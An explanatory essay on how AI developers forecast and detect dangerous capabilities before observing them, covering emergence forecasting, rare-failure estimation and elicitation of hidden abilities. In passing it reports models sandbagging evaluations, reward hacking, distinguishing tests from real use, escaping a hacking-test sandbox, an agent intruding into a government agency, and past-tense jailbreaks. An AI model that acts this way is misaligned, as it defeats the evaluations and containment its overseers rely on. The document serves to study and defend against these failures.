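# Intervening on AI systems before dangerous behaviour can be observed

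## What it means to act before a danger is seen

AI developers normally restrict a model because of something it has done, in a test or in use, but sometimes they act earlier, on a suspicion or a forecast. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, to stop sophisticated attackers from misusing or stealing it. Anthropic applied these protections under its own policy because it could not establish that the model fell well short of its danger threshold, although nobody had shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

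The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the science for governments, found that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Developers can also act before a model is finished, by leaving documents out of the training data or by changing the training itself so that a bad tendency does not develop. In each case they act on an inference about the danger instead of an observation of it, so the value of the measure depends largely on how sound the inference is.

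### How training produces abilities that nobody wrote

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. It passes text through many layers of simple calculations to produce a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Training searches for parameter values that make those probabilities good.

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model does on a given example. For next-word prediction it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 1.39 if *p* was 0.25, about 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, and zero if *p* was 1. The *gradient* lists, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers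 the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

Developers choose a model's training data and loss but do not specify its capabilities, so whatever helps to lower the loss may develop, whether or not they want it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one reason developers find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do is that the training objective often captures only part of what they intend.

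A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, change with each new prompt. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is above a cut-off. A probe trained on the activations behind many answers labelled honest or dishonest may learn to tell the two apart in new cases, even when the wording does not reveal which is which. A good score shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

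A *capability* is something a model can do when someone prompts, equips or trains it to try. A *trait*, or disposition, is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving users or complying with harmful requests. A model can easily have one without the other. It may be able to write an attack program but refuse every request for one, or it may comply at once but produce code that does not run. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, similarly distinguishes "capability limitation", which tries to keep knowledge out of a model, from "behavioral alignment", which shapes the model's responses without removing its knowledge.

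### Where in a model's life a danger shows

After collecting and cleaning the data, a developer runs *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other material. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Staff can watch the loss fall throughout, but the loss is an average over all the data, so a new skill in one narrow and dangerous field barely changes it.

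The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one of helpful answers and refusals. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs and receives a reward or penalty for each, based on either human ratings or an automatic check that a calculation or program is correct. This is often when models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, begin to take actions such as running programs. Developers alternate between this kind of training and *testing* until they are satisfied with the results. The company's staff may begin *internal use* well before *release*, when outsiders get the model through an online service or as weights to download.

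A dangerous capability usually arises during training, but people see it only when someone asks the model to use it, mostly in testing. A trait can stay hidden longer, since it may depend on circumstances that no test reproduces. Early AI policy nevertheless focused on checking models before release. David Janků, in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, objected that by then the dangerous model already exists inside the laboratory, where someone may steal it or accidentally release it.

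Events have supported him on that point, since harm has occurred during a test that was supposed to reveal the danger. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models, one of them unreleased, left the isolated environment of a hacking test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models.

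A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, as its safety policy defines them, in an upcoming model named Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release and also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at all stages of training. By 1 September, further evaluations had persuaded the company that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's suspicion was right, at least by its own later judgement, but one case cannot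 show how often such suspicions are right.

### Four situations behind a clean test result

A model that passes its tests may well be harmless. There are also four ways it can pass even though a danger exists or will arise later, and they require different methods.

An *expected capability* is one that a model lacks but that the developer has reason to think a later model, or the same model after more training, will have. In early 2025, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began putting them in place anyway, for models it expected soon. A developer needs a forecast to estimate when such a capability will arrive. Searching Sonnet 3.7 for it would have revealed little about the timing.

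A *latent capability* is one that a model already has but ordinary testing does not show. A model may refuse a request during testing but answer it when it is worded differently. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. They also cite experiments that produced *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. *Elicitation* helps reveal latent capabilities by using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do.

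A *forming trait* is a harmful tendency that training has begun to instil but that has not yet changed the model's behaviour. The 2025 survey by Bengio and colleagues describes models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code and that afterwards gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. The researchers observed the end of this process, but there may be an earlier period when the model's answers still look normal while the dataset or the activations already contain signs of the coming change. A developer who can read those signs could stop or redirect the training. Only experiments can settle how long that period lasts and whether the signs are reliable.

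A *rare behaviour* does occur, but too seldom for a test of ordinary size to catch it. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million requests. A test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the failure even once, and a developer who wanted a 95 per cent chance would need about three million prompts. But at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. If each of them sent one request a week to a model with this flaw, the failure would happen around 700 times a week.

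A developer seldom knows which of these situations it is facing. The capability that worried Anthropic in Claude Opus 4 may have been latent, or still a model or two away. The distinction is still useful because a method that suits one situation can mislead in another. Sandbagging would make a forecast extrapolated from test scores unreliable. Good elicitation shows what a model can do at its best but may miss a trait that is only starting to form. A probe on a model's activations cannot find an ability the model does not yet have.

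### Reasons to wait, and reasons not to

There is a serious case for waiting until someone has observed the danger, because a developer that has seen a model misbehave can reproduce the failure, study it, and check whether a remedy works. A developer that acts on a prediction can't check its remedy this way, because if nothing bad happens, the safeguard may have worked or there may never have been a danger.

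Early action also restricts things that people need. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the training data that would help an attacker modify a pathogen also help a model assist with vaccine development. A developer that removed all such material would badly damage the model for legitimate science. Safeguards at the point of use can also disrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards it built for Astra may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and may slow or stop tasks, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Astra's users face these disruptions because the developer considers the danger real, and they would have faced them without any benefit if that suspicion had been wrong.

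However, harm may occur before anyone observes a danger. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June. In this case, the dangerous behaviour observed was the intrusion itself.

A developer who waits for evidence of danger may also miss it by looking in the wrong place. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did. The same report notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. When they do, a good test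 result is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside the test.

Delay can also make a danger harder or impossible to remedy. Capabilities are hard to remove once a model has learned them, and nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

How much this matters depends on the harm. If a model gives rude answers, its developer can wait for complaints and correct it, with little lost. But if a model helps someone build a weapon that could kill many people, the first clear evidence of the danger might be the catastrophe itself, when it is too late to prevent it.

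### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma", and it is central to the February 2026 edition of their report. AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. The report attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not. Slow institutions make it worse, since the best systems improve noticeably from month to month and major legislation typically takes years. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and offers no rule for choosing between the two errors. It also illustrates how evidence lags behind events, because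 its own evidence ends in December 2025, before the intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia.

A developer faces a somewhat different form of the dilemma. It can run tests that no government can, and it sees results months before anyone else, so it has less excuse for ignorance. But its incentives favour waiting to intervene, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

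Some measures are also easier for a developer to reverse than others. If a filter on a model's answers proves unnecessary, the developer can loosen it without retraining anything. If it left a whole subject out of pretraining and the fear proves groundless, it has to teach the model that subject afterwards or train again from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. The developer also has to decide whether to leave a subject out before there is any model to test.

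## Forecasting a capability or a rare failure

Before training a large model, a developer can predict its average loss quite well. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more *compute* (arithmetic operations) for pretraining, so they can estimate a large run's final loss from a few small runs. Individual abilities improve much less regularly. Successively larger models may do no better than chance on a task and then begin to succeed over a fairly narrow range of sizes, a pattern researchers call *emergence*.

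Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1 per cent of the problems, while one that does so nine times in ten will solve 35 per cent, so gradual progress on the steps looks like a leap in the score. A finer measure would have given some warning here, but finer measures don't always do so. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still saw emergence on two standard benchmarks after they replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability of the correct answer. A developer worried about attack programs also needs to know when they will work, and measuring how close they are to working only partly answers that.

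*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) attributes the difficulty to a structural break. The formula that fits small models stops applying at some size, so results from models below that size cannot show how larger ones will perform. Forecasters therefore need another measurement that already varies while the task score is still flat. Researchers have looked for one in how weak models respond to fine-tuning, in the circuits that form during training, and in the probabilities of answers that a model almost never gives.

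### Across model sizes

Snell's group takes *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, that are all too weak to do a task when prompted with a few worked examples. The researchers fine-tune each checkpoint on the task several times, using different amounts of data. Fine-tuned checkpoints begin to succeed earlier in pretraining than prompted ones, and more fine-tuning data makes the onset earlier. The researchers measure how much later the onset comes as the data shrinks, then extend that trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

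For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, they model the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which success begins. While L is above E, the score stays at B. Once L drops below E, the score climbs in a straight line with slope A. The "emergence law" then describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

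E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit k, α, C, A and B jointly to all the fine-tuning results. With invented values of k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.4, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples would begin to succeed at a loss of 2.09, and one fine-tuned on 100 examples at 1.86. Setting D = 5, for a prompt with five examples, gives 1.56. The researchers would then forecast that models will begin to do the task without fine-tuning when pretraining brings their loss down to 1.56, even if every model in the experiment has a loss well above that.

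Snell and colleagues tested the law with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, on four tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which do learn the tasks, to find the true onset. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 *nats* of the true onset (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

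The researchers then discarded the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, they could forecast success using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. On GSM8K, the figure was 3.9 times, although one forecast between two successful ones narrowly missed the 0.1-nat threshold. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, the figures were only 2.3 and 1.9 times.

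They also tried APPS, a harder benchmark of difficult programming problems. The three LLaMA 2 models they had, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved between 0.04 and 0.16 per cent of the problems. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers forecast that a model of the same family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. This shows that the method can be applied to a hard task, but the forecast is untested because checking it would require a model of that size trained on the same data.

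The APPS calculation also gives an idea of how wide a margin of 0.1 nats is. The forecast onset was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, which would have to grow by a factor of 4.6 to reach it. On the same curve, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to a factor of nearly three in size. Most of the errors on the four tested tasks were smaller than 0.1 nats, but a developer planning its next model would want to know whether the danger will appear in that model or in the one after it.

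If each new model uses ten times the compute of the last, a forecast that reaches only four times ahead in compute doesn't cover even one generation. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's prediction of some GPT-4 scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, which was possible because the small models could already do the tasks to some extent. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the onset. It may speed up a change inside the model or expose an ability that is already there. They also warn that the law may not hold for models with a different architecture or training method, or for agents that must combine many skills. Another problem is that forecasting a dangerous capability this way would require the developer to assemble a dataset of the dangerous task and train models on it.

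No direct replication on a newer family of models seems to have appeared. Much of the later work extrapolates performance curves for tasks on which models already score above chance, and even that is difficult. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably. A good fit to past scores is weak evidence that a forecast will hold. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), several formulas fitted the known scores well but performed very differently when extrapolated.

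*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of public models to predict how score curves will continue, instead of using a fixed formula. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. That average could still hide a large error on a single task where the score rises suddenly.

Benchmark scores are a proxy for the harm people fear. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting *uplift*, meaning how much more harm a person could do with a model than without it. Experiments with human participants can take months, and new models arrive faster than that, so the paper proposes training a statistical model on past experiments to estimate a new AI model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift passes a set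 threshold. The abilities that signal a biological risk may differ from those that signal a jump in hacking skill, so each danger would need its own predictors.

Even a perfect law relating ability to size would leave some uncertainty about any particular model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints, at several sizes and with ten *seeds* per size. A seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters. The ability to do a simple repetition task appeared at different points in training for different seeds. Some runs at the smaller sizes never acquired it, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Because runs of the same size can differ in this way, a developer training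 one expensive model wants a signal from that particular run.

### Within one training run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for such a signal for *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Q7 K2" appeared earlier and "Q7" appears again, a model with induction predicts "K2". Researchers already knew how models do this. Most language models are *transformers*, which contain *attention heads* that let the calculation at one position draw on earlier positions. A *previous-token head* in an early layer records at each position which token (word or word fragment) came just before it. An *induction head* in a later layer then finds the earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

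The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so Howe used the previous-token head as a *precursor*, a measurable change that comes before the capability. The alarm goes off when any first-layer head scores at least 0.10 for attention to the preceding token. Induction counts as present when the model has gained an advantage of 2 nats on repeated sequences at two checks in a row, which means it gives the right token about 7.4 times the probability.

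Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the *rank correlation* between the two times, which is 1 when both put the runs in the same order, was 0.977. A rule based on the ordinary training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs just as well. But its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change while it was happening.

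A precursor that always appears would also score well in these 30 runs, because induction arrived in every one. Howe therefore trained 15 control models that could not acquire induction. Ten saw the same language with all repetition removed, so copying would not help them, and five had a single layer, which cannot hold the two-stage circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe then fixed the rule that induction would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before testing it on new runs. The forecast was right in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

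The simple alarm did badly in a further test, as Howe had predicted. In the original language, a previous-token head is useful mainly for copying. Howe built another language in which the preceding token also helps with ordinary prediction, so the head is useful even to a model that never learns induction. When Howe trained ten models on this language and blocked them from learning induction, the alarm went off in all ten. Also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same check removed all ten false alarms. In ten runs where induction did arrive, the combined alarm ranked the arrival times perfectly and went off a median of 1,900 steps ahead.

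The fixed delay of about 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the *learning rate*, the size of each parameter update, made the gap between alarm and arrival 2.27 times longer. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to induction, with a median of 0.843, so arrival comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step (1/0.843). For an alarm at step 5,000, this rule forecasts arrival at step 5,950, and Howe's range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step runs from 5,550 to 6,800. An alarm at step 50,000 would give ten times as much notice, with ten times as much uncertainty. The rule held in all five runs of a new test at another learning rate, though nobody has explained why the fraction is about 0.84.

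This is a single-author preprint, and Howe ran the experiments on tiny models with one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions beforehand, but in Howe's own public code repository rather than with a third party. The main limitation is that the method needs a capability whose mechanism researchers already understand, and nobody knows what the precursor would be for most of the abilities that worry developers. Howe acknowledges this, and adds that a leading laboratory has only one run of its largest model and no control runs in which the capability was blocked. Howe's care over those controls is still the most useful part of the work. In an earlier set of experiments on small networks, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning until new controls showed that it mostly reflected a change Howe had made to the training.

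Another single-author preprint, Dong's *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), offers some support and a reason why behaviour gives so little warning. Dong argues that a circuit adds nothing to performance until its last parts line up, so the model's behaviour does not change before then. Disabling one part of a finished circuit left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, far less than if each part contributed its share. Dong calibrated a clock on the same previous-token precursor in five public models and used it to estimate when induction arrived in six others, with a median error of 5 per cent. Clocks based on 200 randomly chosen heads did no better than guessing. But both authors studied the same circuit, partly in the same public models, so Dong's result only weakly confirms the earlier one.

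Dong also found that whether the ability appeared at all could depend on the training data. Induction formed in all ten runs in which the share of repetitive text was above a threshold, and in none of the twelve below it. If dangerous abilities behaved similarly, a forecast would have to specify the data as well as the size of the model, and a developer could change the outcome by changing the data. The experiments covered simple circuits in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so it is very uncertain whether the result extends to dangerous abilities.

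Forecasts of behaviour that developers do worry about are at an earlier stage. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a loophole that earns reward in reinforcement learning without doing the intended task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, reports a predictor of future reward hacking based on measurements of the training process. Given one case that will lead to hacking and one that won't, the predictor gives the first a higher risk 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is useful for deciding which training runs to watch, but too weak to justify stopping a run by itself.

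*SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast, before reinforcement learning begins, the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts will exploit the loophole. A model that hardly cheats at the start may reach this point before one that already cheats now and then, because it may discover the exploit during training and its use may then grow quickly. The same starting model can also develop very differently when researchers change the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of attempts per task. Testing only the starting model would therefore miss much of the risk, so *SimHack* forecasts from the whole training recipe, using earlier runs to learn how models tend to develop under such recipes.

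### Across numbers of queries

A finished model poses a different forecasting problem, that of the rare failure which ordinary tests are too small to catch. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each request. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This equals 5 per cent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Ten thousand clean trials still allow a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion queries. (Howe's corrected alarm had no false alarms in 33 control runs, which by the same rule still allows a rate of about 9 per cent.)

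The rule assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. More testing helps slowly, because doubling the number of clean trials only halves the upper limit on the failure rate. The rule also covers only how often failures occur, not how severe they can be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

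One way to forecast rare failures is to get more information from each trial. A model's answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to bypass that training. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached only 63.9 per cent, so models with the same score on single answers can differ under repeated sampling.

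In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast behaviours that may not appear in testing. They use a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if none of 1,000 queries produces the behaviour when each is tested once, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others. The researchers measure how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries grows, and extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of queries.

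They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries whose score is above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions log S is close to a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score that only one query in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert this score back into a probability to get the forecast for the worst query among n.

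Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01 (10⁻²). The exponent halves as the number of queries grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If the straight line continues, it will halve again with every further tenfold increase.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
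| 100 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 | forecast |

The worst query in the test would produce the behaviour only about once in a hundred attempts, but in a deployment of a million queries, the developer should expect one that produces it more than half the time.

Many low-risk queries can together pose the same danger. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and the share of queries whose chance of producing the behaviour exceeds a chosen threshold.

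For their main experiments they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast's errors were usually overestimates, which are safer than underestimates. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

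These figures mostly concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for a model giving useful help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tested a model on multiple-choice questions with two possible actions, one of them power-seeking or self-preserving, under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had tipped the model towards the bad choice, which is where a developer would need the forecast.

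The method depends on the test queries resembling those in use, on the top of the distribution being straight, and on ten scores being enough to find the line. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to reach deployments of billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and a line that is straight over the first three may not stay straight over the rest.

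Later work found the forecast less reliable on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on prompts that a public collection marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though they had extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050 others drawn at random from the same pool.

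Their analysis splits the error, the forecast minus the true value, into approximately T + C − G. T is noise from having few test scores, C comes from any curve in the line that is assumed to be straight, and G comes from a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. The usual way of fitting the line makes T positive on average, which may be why the earlier forecasts tended to be too high. G always lowers the forecast. If the test set contains none of the rare prompts that would make a model comply with a dangerous request, the scores on common prompts may not reveal that such prompts exist.

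Rare kinds of query may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, though a bend in the line can also make the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each substance by giving one model one instruction, so the queries were probably fairly uniform. Real users are more varied, and attackers look for kinds of query that the developer has not thought of.

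No forecaster who sees only common queries can correct for this, so Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, and penalise the difference between the forecast and the truth. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. The training needs a rule that blocks changes towards higher risk. Without it, the forecast improved but the worst chance of a leak rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent, because a reliably bad model is also predictable. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on kinds of query represented in the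 training.

Other successors measure elicitation probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, then sample answers from that version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful answer in proportion to p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000, then 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as roughly a thousandth, so they add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers for a decent estimate. In their experiments the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times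 fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what is harmful.

In the same experiments, paraphrasing a request with no attempt to trick the model changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability ranged from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30 per cent of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the other 70 per cent, with good results. That is an easy test, because the second group is little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts versions of the same requests in both.

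Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe one. Partway through the answers, they shift their sampling towards those whose activations suggest a failure is coming. A related technique breaks a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a million can consist of six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, and researchers can estimate each stage from a modest number of samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) focuses on how to score such estimates fairly when the true values lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Unlike extrapolation, these techniques produce the failure during the test. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this could be dangerous if the failure is severe, for instance when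 the model can act on real systems.

### The record so far

The successes above concern school mathematics, pattern copying and single answers. Public forecasts about the most capable systems rest mostly on human judgement and trend lines, and recently they have tended to underestimate these systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent when the puzzles came out in March 2026. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had reached 62.7 per cent by September, when run on the foundation's standard software for comparing models.

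A forecaster fitting a curve in March would have had only scores close to zero. The method of Snell and colleagues was designed for that situation, but it requires a model's weights, a series of weaker checkpoints and a training set of similar puzzles, which outsiders would not have had. It also measures a model's strength by pretraining loss alone, and much of the gain may have come from later training. The score also depended on the software used with the model. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions, so a forecaster would have needed to specify which software the model would use.

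Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For a safety team, underestimating progress is worse than overestimating it, because safeguards planned for the forecast date would come too late.

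Neither case shows how often forecasts are wrong. People talk about ARC-AGI-3 because its score rose sharply, and they pay less attention to benchmarks that stayed flat or to feared abilities that never appeared. To measure an error rate, developers would have to write down dates and probabilities for many capabilities in advance, and publish the misses and false alarms along with the hits.

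## Finding capabilities a model has but does not show

When a finished model scores badly on a dangerous task, its developer has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or has it but didn't show it. A model that has the ability may score badly because it refused the questions, because the testers used a poor prompt or left out a tool it needed, or because it is sandbagging, which means doing worse because it is being tested.

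*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but cannot include a whole French–English dictionary. The capability is *hidden* from anyone who does not know a prompt that works.

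### Telling the explanations apart

Refusal is the easiest explanation to check. Developers also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with harmful requests. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the normal version refused to run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one by itself, so refusals were not hiding the full ability.

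Testers can check for weak prompting by adding worked examples, tools and repeated attempts. If the score rises, the first result understated the model's capability. If it doesn't, the model may lack the capability, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

One proposed test for sandbagging comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to catch patients who feign memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers will get about 25 per cent on questions with four options. A score as low as 10 out of 100 would happen by luck only about once in 7,000 tries, so a person who gets it probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The test failed because the models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation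 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B put 58 per cent of its answers in just two positions. That pattern is itself a warning sign, but according to the paper, a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

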